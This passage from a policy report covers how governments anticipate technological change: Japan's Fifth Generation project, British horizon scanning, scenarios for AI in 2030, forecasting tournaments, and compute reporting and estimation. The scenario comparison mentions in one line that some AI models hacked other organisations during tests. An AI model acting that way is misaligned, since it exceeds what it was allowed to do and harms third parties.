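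The speakers most admired GHC, a programming language in which many logical processes can run at once, and PIMOS, a complete operating system that ICOT had built with a language of this kind. Shapiro thought ICOT had reached its technical goals. Supporters had hoped to prove logic programming superior, but ICOT's applications showed only that it was practical. Shapiro said ICOT had developed them in an artificial setup, and he thought applications should come from people who needed them. The software also ran only on ICOT's own machines, so few outsiders could try it. According to Tick, most foreign researchers saw the lack of commercially competitive hardware as the main failure.

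Cheap general-purpose computers made that failure hard to avoid. A machine designed for one style of programming has to be much faster than an ordinary one to justify its price and the work of rewriting software for it. Makers of ordinary microprocessors could spread design costs over huge sales and release faster chips every few years, so a specialised machine could lose its speed advantage before its designers had finished it.

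Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System 360, recommended powerful microcomputers in his dissent to a Pentagon advisory report of December 1984. Market forces were already improving these machines. Roland and Shiman say that the American programme did not anticipate this improvement either. By 1992 Shapiro was urging ICOT to adapt its software to standard workstations and even personal computers. MITI decided to give the software away, and the *FGCS Digital Archive* shows that follow-up work continued for two more years.

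### Was the West fooled?

The usual verdict, that Japan frightened the West into an expensive race against a project that came to nothing, is partly right about Japan's intentions. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) maintain in *Japan's technology policy* that industrial competitiveness "was never the goal" and that MITI was paying for basic research to benefit the international community. Garvey agrees that the project included no plans for commercial products, and calls it the first of Japan's post-war national computing projects to centre on basic research. Observers who judged MITI by its earlier record would have expected products. They were wrong to see a plan for domination, but Nakamura and Shibuya's "never" seems too strong, because computer manufacturers supplied the staff and Shapiro's 1982 report described systems meant for the main applications of the coming decade.

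Some Americans judged Japan's technical approach correctly. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, and Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, visited Japan and concluded that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong path. However, their own programme, Strategic Computing, pursued some of the same technology. Kahn's draft plan of May 1983 included logic machines that would go from 10,000 inferences per second to 100 million by 1990. Strategic Computing never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised, and its managers dropped the weaker parts and continued under the name "high performance computing". Both countries had overestimated what AI could do within ten years, and visits to Japanese laboratories could not have corrected this mistake because the visitors shared it.

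The verdict is least convincing about the people who asked for the money. Cooper later said that he had used the Japanese threat "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress, and that he had gone to Japan to gather material for the argument. Kahn's first proposal, in September 1982, cited competition with Japan to justify the spending. The May 1983 draft cited the Soviet Union instead, although the three main areas of research were the same.

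Cooper's recollection calls for some caution because, as Garvey notes, many Americans claimed after the project failed that they had seen through it all along. But Battista's complaint about DARPA's indifference supports Cooper's account, and it dates from April 1983, before anyone knew how the project would end. Congress seems to have acted on the warning even though the officials best placed to check it did not believe it.

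Japan's published budget was a fairly accurate guide to what it would spend. The final ¥54.15 billion came to $416.54 million by Ishikawa's conversion, against the $500 million expected. Comparing this with other countries' spending was harder because the dollar total depends on the exchange rate used. Ishikawa's conversion implies about 130 yen to the dollar, but at the 1982 rate of roughly 250, the total would be less than $220 million. The sum was modest at either rate, given that DARPA planned to spend $150 million in 1986 alone. Yet in 1982 Kahn had warned that Japan meant to spend five times as much as the United States on general AI technology. An announced budget is good evidence of a government's priorities, but not of whether the research will work.

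### Was the money well spent anyway?

Some participants thought the race had been beneficial, whatever its cause. Wolfgang Bibel, a German computer scientist at the 1992 workshop, argued in his *Evaluation Report* that Alvey, ESPRIT and the American consortium were direct consequences of the Japanese project, and that all had advanced information technology. He also credited ICOT with training hundreds of young Japanese researchers through its links with companies and universities. Roland and Shiman, whose history DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, credit Strategic Computing with some remarkable technical successes.

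In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, a review of their book, Bowen notes that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no funding while DARPA spent huge sums on AI, and wonders what would have happened if DARPA's programme had supported networking research instead. The contrast is a little unfair to DARPA, whose plan set aside $79 million of the first three years' $295 million for infrastructure, including network services, research machines and chip production.

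Britain's Alvey programme was held to account, contrary to Garvey's complaint that nobody scrutinised the Western programmes as they did Japan's. Before the programme ended, Keliher's *Policy-Making in Information Technology* (1987) examined how the government had decided on it. The University of Manchester's *To every thing there is a season* (2018) reports that researchers from Manchester and Sussex evaluated the programme while it ran, from 1983 to 1990. Evaluators in that position can record what the funded teams produced, but they cannot compare it with what would have happened in Britain without Alvey.

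## Horizon-scanning units and forecasting tournaments

The Americans who assessed the Soviet bomb and Japan's computers knew which foreign project to watch. A horizon-scanning unit must notice developments that no minister has asked about, without a known project to watch. Britain has set up central units for this several times, and its officials told Parliament that the work had done little to change policy. American intelligence instead paid researchers to compete at forecasting and scored their forecasts against what happened.

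### Britain's central units

Britain's Foresight programme began in 1994 and later spent about two years on each subject, such as flooding or obesity. The Horizon Scanning Centre joined it in 2005, according to POST's *Futures and Foresight* (2009), a briefing from Parliament's science office. The centre trained officials and ran short projects that looked 10 to 15 years ahead, and by 2009 it had completed more than 30 with twenty departments. Civil Service College Singapore's *Mainstreaming the Praxis of Foresight* describes how its staff also used the Sigma Scan, a collection of trends reaching 20 to 80 years ahead. For the 2007 spending review, the staff identified eight groups of potentially disruptive technologies for every department to consider.

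In written evidence to MPs in 2013, HM Government said some of this work had affected policy. It credited a 2004 Foresight report with significantly influencing its 20-year flood strategy, and a 2006 report on infectious diseases with driving a £55 million investment in diagnostics. But the government was judging its own work, and it conceded that there was "no hard or fast mechanism" to test effectiveness. In 2009 POST had found no evaluation of such work that was both systematic and open. It also cited research showing that many departments "tempered" their scenarios before ministers saw them, which makes the scenarios much less useful.

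The effort then shrank when the Cabinet Office scrapped its security-oriented scanning team in 2010. It rebuilt the capability three years later, a reversal that Ross (2013) found ironic in *Civil servants have built a telescope*. The rebuilding followed a review by Jon Day, chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee. Sir Jeremy Heywood, Britain's most senior civil servant, had commissioned the review in 2012 because he worried that departments were not planning together for the long term.

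Day told the Science and Technology Committee, in *Oral evidence* (2013), that he had expected to find too few trained people but found capable groups that chose their own topics and wrote for no particular reader. Their finished work was "thrown over the wall" to policy officials, and nobody followed it up. The Ministry of Defence produced a large study of global trends that Day thought excellent, but most of the government did not know it existed. A senior academic had told him that governments had tried to revive horizon scanning nine or ten times since the 1950s and failed each time.

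Under the new programme, Heywood's group of permanent secretaries, the officials who run departments, commissioned work from networks of departmental experts, and a second group under Day challenged it. They began with five topics: emerging technologies, emerging economies, the supply of resources, young people's social attitudes and demographic change. Day wanted papers of five or six pages for the senior group. Oliver Letwin, the responsible minister, told the Science and Technology Committee that the central staff amounted to about two full-time posts in the Cabinet Office (*Oral evidence*, 2014). In the same session, Heywood said that some Foresight reports had been brilliant but had not had much effect on how the government thought. He would judge the new programme by whether it changed what policymakers did, and said "we will quietly pack up and move on" if it had not done so within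 a couple of years.

In May 2014 the committee complained chiefly that the new bodies consisted entirely of civil servants, according to UK Parliament's *Flawed 'horizon scanning' programme an 'echo chamber' for Government views* (2014). The MPs admired Foresight and blamed its weak influence on its location in the business department, away from the centre of government. The government's reply, printed in the Science and Technology Committee's *Government horizon scanning* (2014), pointed to a symposium with more than 200 delegates and a technology network that included the Royal Society and BP. It also reported that Heywood had merged the two central teams that March. The government refused to move Foresight's parent office or to review each department's scanning regularly. It listed a study of resource nationalism among the first year's achievements because the study had led to a new group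 of directors, a modest result given that such a group may not change policy.

*Will the UK Government's new Horizon Scanning programme work?*, from SOIF, an organisation that promotes foresight, offered a different explanation. Scanning is useful only if it challenges existing policy and has some means of getting that policy changed. The programme met neither condition, because departments wrote the papers themselves and could ignore them. Later events support SOIF's explanation better than the committee's, since the programme was at the centre of government and had the backing of the most senior civil servant, yet still faded. Civil Service World reported that another committee of MPs found a team of five and called it "much too small". The government has since closed it. Today the Government Office for Science trains officials and runs a scanning service for emerging technologies, and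 a separate foresight team works inside the Cabinet Office.

Singapore placed its Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme at the centre of government from the start. It launched the programme in 2004, after the discovery of a terrorist plot and the SARS epidemic had both taken it by surprise, and put it under the national security secretariat attached to the prime minister's office. It also invested in shared software that searches large collections of text for weak signals and lets analysts in different agencies compare their interpretations. In 2009 it added a Centre for Strategic Futures for broader questions. This design addresses the separation between departments that Day found in Britain. It is hard for outsiders to judge whether the programme has produced better warnings, since security agencies are among its main users.

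### Britain's scenarios for AI in 2030

Scenarios are contrasting descriptions of plausible futures that officials can use to test a plan. The Government Office for Science's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2025), written in 2023 with help from more than 50 experts, explains why the office preferred them to a forecast. Experts disagreed over how to measure progress and when artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as broadly capable as a person, would arrive, with answers ranging from 2025 to 2070 to never. The office also called quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" that often under- or overestimates technological progress.

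The office built its scenarios from five uncertainties:

- how capable AI would become
- who would own it, who could use it and what might constrain its development
- how safe it would be
- how widely people would use it
- how far countries would cooperate or compete

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes the method. Analysts defined two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 possible combinations. They compared every outcome with every other and removed combinations that made no sense together, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, and the office wrote a narrative for each. The vote selected for variety, so a scenario's place in the final five does not mean that anyone thought it likely.

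With four years still to run, the five can be compared with the position in late 2026:

| Scenario for 2030 | What it describes | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Highly capable open models act autonomously, and misuse and accidents do serious harm | Partly matched: models work autonomously and some hacked other organisations during tests, but in companies' own hands |
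| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Companies deploy capable but narrow systems, automation threatens jobs and the public objects | Partly matched: use has spread fast, but of general systems, and the scale of job losses is still uncertain |
| AI "Wild West" | Many owners run moderately capable systems, including tools made for crime | Partly matched: open-weight models are widely available, but a few companies dominate the frontier |
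| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Very capable general systems enter daily life faster than anyone can test them fully | The closest match |
| AI Disappoints | Progress is slow, businesses struggle to use AI and investors look elsewhere | The poorest match |

Autonomy has changed most. In 2023 the office noted that AutoGPT, an early program meant to pursue goals by itself, frequently got stuck in a loop. Its 2026 update cites time horizons for software tasks from METR, an independent testing organisation. The time horizon at a success rate of about 50 per cent rose from roughly four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The office had also listed four things that could make the existing approach falter: a shortage of computing power, a plateau in the gains from larger models, a lack of good training data and slow adoption. None had stopped progress by the 2026 update.

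The 2026 update adds labour displacement as a sixth uncertainty and replaces all five scenarios. In two of them, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows and AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks, with good results for workers in the first and widespread job losses in the second. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and systems that do not act as intended pose severe risks. Even the slow scenarios now start from models that surpass experts in some fields. A department that tested a plan only against the 2023 scenarios may therefore have tested it too leniently, particularly if it took the AI Disappoints scenario seriously.

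The office says departments have used the earlier scenarios widely. It left estimates of likelihood and any action by the British government out of the new ones so that officials can add a policy and ask what difference it would make.

### Looking for new fields in papers and patents

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, tested whether computers could do part of the scanning. Its FUSE programme (Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition) began in 2011. IARPA hypothesized that a new technical field leaves traces in the literature before most people notice it. Researchers adopt a common term for their work, groups that had worked separately start to cite one another, and patents follow papers.

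The research teams built systems that scanned millions of papers and patents, in languages including English and Chinese, and flagged fields that seemed to be emerging. Each flagged field had to come with evidence so that an analyst could see why it was chosen. Researchers can test such a system without waiting years for a result by giving it only documents published before a certain date, having it predict which terms will become prominent, and comparing its predictions with later papers.

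A group at Columbia University that took part in FUSE published one such experiment in 2016, using 3.8 million full-text articles and 48 million records with only details such as authors and citations. The full text predicted a scientific term's future impact significantly better than the records did, despite the smaller number of articles. The best predictions used both. This supports IARPA's hypothesis that the wording of papers contains early signs. But prominence in later papers is a narrow measure of success, because a field can attract thousands of papers without producing anything a government needs to prepare for.

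The method also fails when researchers stop publishing, as Soviet physicists did and as AI companies increasingly have. A lack of papers can itself be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who knew who should have been publishing on nuclear fission, noticed that American journals no longer carried work on it and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be building a bomb. A program that ranks fields by the growth of their literature would instead have marked fission as declining.

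### Scoring human forecasters

IARPA also tested human forecasters through its Aggregative Contingent Estimation programme (ACE), which ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. University teams answered about 500 questions on world affairs, such as whether a leader would lose power or a country would leave the euro. Most questions covered events between one month and one year away. The teams recruited volunteers and submitted a combined probability for each open question every day.

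The organisers used the Brier score, which measures how far a probability was from what happened. In the version ACE used, a forecaster takes each possible outcome, subtracts what happened (1 if it occurred, 0 if not) from the probability given, squares the difference and adds up the results. Suppose someone gives an event an 80 per cent chance, and so a 20 per cent chance of not happening:

- If the event happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08.
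- If it does not, the score is (0.8 − 0)² + (0.2 − 1)² = 1.28.

A score of zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.5 on every question. Squaring the errors penalises confident mistakes heavily, so forecasters do best over many questions by stating what they really believe. A single score means little, because sensible 80 per cent forecasts will fail one time in five.

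IARPA asked the teams to beat the simple average of a control group by 20 per cent in the first year and by 50 per cent in the fourth. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, beat that average by about 60 per cent in the first year and 78 per cent in the second, after which IARPA dropped the other teams. Tetlock and Mellers also ran experiments among their own volunteers. They randomly assigned some to an hour's training in probability, which improved accuracy by about 10 per cent over the year. They put others into teams, which did better than people working alone.

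They called the most accurate 2 per cent "superforecasters". In the first year this group scored 0.25 on average, against 0.37 for everyone else, and most of its members stayed well above average in later years, so luck cannot explain much of the difference. The project also improved its accuracy by giving more weight to people with good records and then pushing the combined forecast towards 0 or 100 per cent. If several people each reach 70 per cent for different reasons, their combined evidence justifies a higher figure.

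When researchers compared a prediction market of the project's volunteers with one of intelligence analysts, who had access to secrets, the two groups did about equally well. Admirers of the project often say that its superforecasters beat such analysts by 30 per cent, but that figure compares the project's best method of combining forecasts with a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies where few people traded. Matching the analysts is still impressive for amateurs, though it is stronger evidence for combining forecasts well than for replacing the analysts.

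### How forecasters did on AI

ACE tested forecasts of political events up to a year ahead, and such events have many historical precedents. Forecasters have done much worse at predicting AI progress over several years. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, ran a tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and disease. Participants first gave probabilities individually, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another. Most of the attention went to their estimates of the risk of human extinction by 2100, but the organisers also included questions about the next few years so that they could check part of the results.

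In 2025 the institute scored the questions that had come due. One was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school mathematicians, by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so that July. The other three concerned scores on benchmarks. These are the average probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

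| Outcome by 2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

On ACE's scale, a forecast of 2.3 per cent for the Olympiad gold would score 1.91, and one of 8.6 per cent would score 1.67. Both Brier scores are far worse than the 0.5 for answering "50 per cent". The four errors are related, since all four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved, and the tournament closed a month before ChatGPT appeared. But both groups underestimated AI progress every time because they assumed that the future would resemble the past, an assumption that is usually right in politics.

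The experts were more accurate on AI, but across all the near-term questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Both expected too much progress in some climate technologies, such as cheap hydrogen. People who had done well on short-term questions disagreed about the long-term danger from AI, so a government cannot use a good short-term record to decide whose view of 2100 to trust.

The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys more than 300 computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from AI companies. The monthly surveys are due to run for three years, so the organisers can track changes in opinion and score the nearer forecasts as they come due, which should reveal errors sooner than a single tournament could. In the first results, from late 2025, the organisers described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030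 and asked members what share of the panel would eventually choose each as closest to the truth. The average answer was 23 per cent for the rapid scenario, in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and compresses years of research into weeks. The organisers can score these answers only by asking members in 2030 what they think happened.

### What scenarios are for

British officials did not want their scenarios scored. When Letwin appeared before the committee in 2014, the MP Graham Stringer objected that nobody in 1994 could have predicted the large-scale migration that followed. Letwin answered that the programme would give departments a common set of futures to plan against, not a single prediction, so that the health department did not assume one thing about a new medical technology while other departments assumed another.

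Preparing for a scenario can be worthwhile even if it never happens, just as a hospital that rehearses for a flood has not made a mistake if the river stays low. But when preparations are expensive, a minister who can afford to prepare for only one of two futures needs some idea of which is more likely, and scenarios without probabilities do not provide that. Departments can also assess their preparation by recording which plans failed against a scenario and what they changed as a result. Such a record would be better evidence than the number of workshops they held.

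An accurate warning does not ensure that a government prepares. From 1997, the US National Intelligence Council, which prepares the intelligence agencies' joint assessments, published a study called *Global Trends* roughly every four years. The 2008 edition said that a new respiratory disease might cause a pandemic before 2025, and that it could start where people and animals live close together, as in parts of China. Covid-19 closely matched this description, but the United States was short of masks and tests when it arrived. The study had described this kind of event more than a decade earlier, but it gave no specific date and nobody was obliged to act on it.

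In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, abolished the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote *Global Trends*, before it finished the next edition. The closure was part of a large cut in her staff. Gabbard's office said the draft broke professional standards of analysis and promoted a political agenda against the president's priorities. The draft is not public, so outsiders cannot check this claim.

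## Computing power: reporting rules and outside estimates

Scenario writers and forecasters relied mostly on opinions and published results. With compute, governments can count something physical, as analysts of the Soviet bomb programme did with calcium. To train a frontier model, a developer first needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, a building to house them and the electricity to run them.

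*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends compute as a proxy for a model's capability and risk because rules based on it leave most of the industry alone. At the time, only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, and they did so once or twice a year.

A government can order developers to report their compute, or it can estimate that compute from outside. The United States began compelling reports in January 2024 and abandoned the effort a year later. The European Union has a reporting requirement in force. Other governments depend heavily on outside estimates for China.

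### Counting the operations in a training run

A language model consists of numbers called parameters. During training it processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the computer adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. For each token, the chips multiply each parameter by another number and add the result to a running total, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. This gives the first formula:

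training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta published both numbers for the largest version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024. It has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which agrees with Meta's own total. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those active parameters.

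Someone who knows the hardware but not the model can use a different formula:

training compute in FLOP = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of their top speed that the chips actually achieve, since they spend part of the time waiting for data. Suppose a company runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and utilisation is 40 per cent:

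100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, reaches roughly that speed with 16-bit numbers. It is about twice as fast with less precise 8-bit numbers, so a count of operations means little unless the precision is known.

Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres adds 14 per cent for other computing equipment, then another 20 to 40 per cent for cooling and other building needs. On these assumptions, 100,000 of these chips and their supporting equipment need about 145 megawatts, and the whole site needs 175 to 205 megawatts.

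Outsiders can use the size of a site's power supply to help estimate how many chips it holds, but they usually have to guess the chips' utilisation, the length of the training run and whether all the chips worked on one model. They can therefore calculate the largest run the site could support in a given time much more reliably than they can determine how its owner used it.

### The American reporting rule

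President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing powerful general-purpose models. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a law of 1950 that lets the president demand information from industry. The order set three thresholds:

- a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations
- a run of more than 10²³ operations for a model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA
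- a computing cluster with a theoretical top speed of more than 10²⁰ operations a second and fast connections between its machines

The 100,000-chip site in the example is exactly at the cluster threshold. At 40 per cent utilisation it would pass 10²⁶ operations after 29 days.

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified on 26 January 2024. BIS later called this a pilot. In September it proposed permanent rules in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal. Companies would have had to notify the bureau every quarter of any run or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them. The questions had to cover at least:

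- training activities, under way or planned, and how the company protected them from attack
- who owned and held the model's trained parameters, and how they were secured
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous or faulty behaviour
- other matters of safety, reliability or national security

Asking about plans was the best feature of the proposal, because officials could have learned about a model months before anyone could test it. A company could still have decided on a month-long run just after one notice and finished it before the next, but officials would have learned of it within the quarter. The burden was small, since BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds and estimated that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on compliance. BIS also noted that the training threshold was higher than the compute behind "all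 or virtually all models in use". The rule would therefore have helped officials prepare for later models but revealed little about existing ones.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and BIS never finalised the proposal. Before the revocation, BIS had collected answers to at least the first survey. These came from major AI developers and providers of computing power, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini in *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. The Defense Production Act bars the government from publishing such answers unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the answers were accurate or whether any official acted on them.

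### Europe's threshold and the AI Office

The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold ten times lower, 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than this poses systemic risk, meaning risk that could affect the whole European market (European Commission, 2025). The cumulative count includes computation used for fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a model, and for generating artificial training data. The Commission can also designate other models as posing systemic risk.

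A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold. According to one of the Act's recitals, as reproduced by DATUREX, early notice helps officials anticipate new models. Early notice matters most for open-weight models, because protective measures are harder to apply once anyone can download the model.

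Officials could not enforce these duties in the first year. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the most advanced models, has been able to demand information and request access to a model for testing. It can also require a company to reduce risks, fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or ask it to restrict or withdraw a model. The office has opened channels for complaints and for employees to report violations, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

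In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission reports that the AI Office received information from developers during that first year and held technical talks with them about how they assess and reduce risks. It planned to continue these talks and to use its new powers only where they were not enough. The Commission does not say how many models were notified or what the office learned about them, so its account is little help in judging whether every developer above the threshold came forward.

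Governments also need to be able to interpret the information they receive. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), published by RAND Europe in December 2025 and reissued by its authors in May 2026, concludes that Europe has limited awareness of frontier AI progress. It finds that the AI Office has a "globally unique legal mandate" to gather information but started with a budget of €46 million, less than half that of Britain's AISI. The office's pay scales and hiring process make it hard to recruit technical staff quickly, and it has no mandate for defence or national security. In 2025 the Commission put the office's staff at more than 125, but only one of its six units is devoted to AI safety. Negele and colleagues estimate that at least 300 people work on AI policy and awareness in AISI and its parent department.

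The national governments do not fill the gap. France has grouped several existing institutes under the name INESIA, which can work on national security but has less stable funding than AISI. Germany has AI specialists in many ministries but no comparable institute. This evidence mostly concerns budgets, staff and mandates, and Negele and colleagues did not test what officials in each country knew. They also limited their main review to publications in English, which could miss some continental work. Even so, their diagnosis seems right for the AI Office, which has far stronger legal powers than AISI but fewer specialists to supervise the same companies.

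The office may soon have many more models to supervise. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months. Experts and European governments had urged the Commission to use its power to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. The American threshold had the opposite problem in 2024, when it covered almost no existing models. Any fixed threshold will cover more models every year as chips get cheaper, so officials need to review it regularly.

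### Estimating compute without the developer's help

Few companies sell advanced AI chips, and the largest, Nvidia, publishes its revenue from them every quarter. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales describes how its researchers use Nvidia's comments to investors to divide this revenue between chip models, then use estimated prices to work out how many chips Nvidia sold. They compare the result with Nvidia's statement that it had shipped seven million chips of its two latest generations by October 2025. Using methods like these, Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

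Sales figures cover most of the market, but they do not show who uses the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, five American companies held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. They rent out much of it, often under secret contracts.

Data centres show where the chips are. Epoch's researchers find sites through news reports, permits and satellite images, and then estimate their compute in four steps:

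1. They identify the type of cooling equipment and count the units and fans.
2. They estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.
3. They convert this into the power available for computing.
4. They infer the type of chip from the owner's known purchases and divide the site's power by the power each chip needs.

Air-quality permits provide a separate check. American companies normally need one for the diesel generators their data centres keep for power cuts, and it states how many generators there are and how powerful each one is. Epoch had six sources for one building that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, and settled on 147 megawatts from figures ranging between 139 and 190.

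The method works well where analysts can see and recognise the equipment. Epoch calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts from seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit. Epoch estimates that its figures for the electrical power available to a site's computing equipment are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80 per cent of the time. That may be too favourable for new sites, since the researchers adjusted their model partly to fit the reference cases used to test it. They once mistook the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings can each hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

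Coverage is a bigger problem than accuracy. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated that its database included 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. Sites below about 100 megawatts are harder for it to find. A government could add its own satellite images, electricity records and customs data. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research company SemiAnalysis has a model of this kind but sells it to businesses, and that Epoch publishes its method without explaining in detail how to read the images.

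Satellite images can reveal a data centre long before it starts operating. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows a site in Inner Mongolia where builders began clearing land in October 2023. The first building with AI chips was working by June 2025, which analysts could tell because its fans were moving fast enough to leave coloured streaks in the images. They saw the same streaks at a second building in May 2026, with cars parked outside, and at a third in August. Anyone watching the site had 20 months' notice of the first building, although early images could not show which chips it would hold.

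Epoch expresses the capacity of such sites in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match the site's top speed in 8-bit operations. It estimates that Horinger has 81,000 H100-equivalents and uses 170 megawatts for computing. The same power could supply about 117,000 actual H100s, so analysts who estimate a site's power correctly can still get its compute wrong if they misjudge its chips. If every building worked on one model at 40 per cent utilisation, Horinger could perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger's capacity at 7 per cent of that of the largest site in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

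### How many AI chips Huawei makes

American officials and outside analysts differed by a factor of four on how many AI chips Huawei, China's leading maker of them, would produce in 2025. On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who then oversaw export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that Huawei could make only 200,000 of its Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). TrendForce, a market research firm, had already cited a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei would deliver more than 800,000. Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) estimates that Huawei made 800,000.

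Part of the difference may come from what each side counted. An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of fast memory. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 used processors from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korean companies, much of which Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled. An estimate of what Chinese factories could make alone would therefore be far below the number of finished chips. Kessler did speak of "production capacity", according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. But he also said that most or all of these chips would go to companies in China, so members of Congress could easily have taken 200,000 as the number those companies would receive. His figure probably encouraged the "false sense of security" he warned them against.

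Estimates of chip output also depend on which component analysts treat as scarce. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that China's most advanced chip factories could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if they made nothing else. Epoch estimates 1.5 million finished chips for 2026, because China cannot make or obtain enough of the fast memory they need.

Counting chips also makes Huawei look closer to Nvidia than it is. Epoch expects Huawei to make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026, but less than 4 per cent as much computing power (880,000 H100-equivalents against 23 million). The Council on Foreign Relations argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch's figures, because a hundred times Huawei's computing power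 in 2026 would be almost four times Nvidia's.

Both sides of the export debate use these numbers. A low estimate of Chinese output can suggest that controls are working, but it also makes foreign chips look more valuable to China, which the Council cites as a reason not to loosen the controls. The Council calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

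### Smuggled chips and China's total

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Analysts estimate how many are smuggled in by extrapolating from the cases that prosecutors and journalists have found. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives an estimate of 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

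Epoch estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. First, its researchers added up smuggling allegations covering almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of this total. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. In the other, reporters found that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported. The researchers then guessed that between 10 and 80 per cent of smuggling had come to light. Second, they multiplied the estimated number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000.

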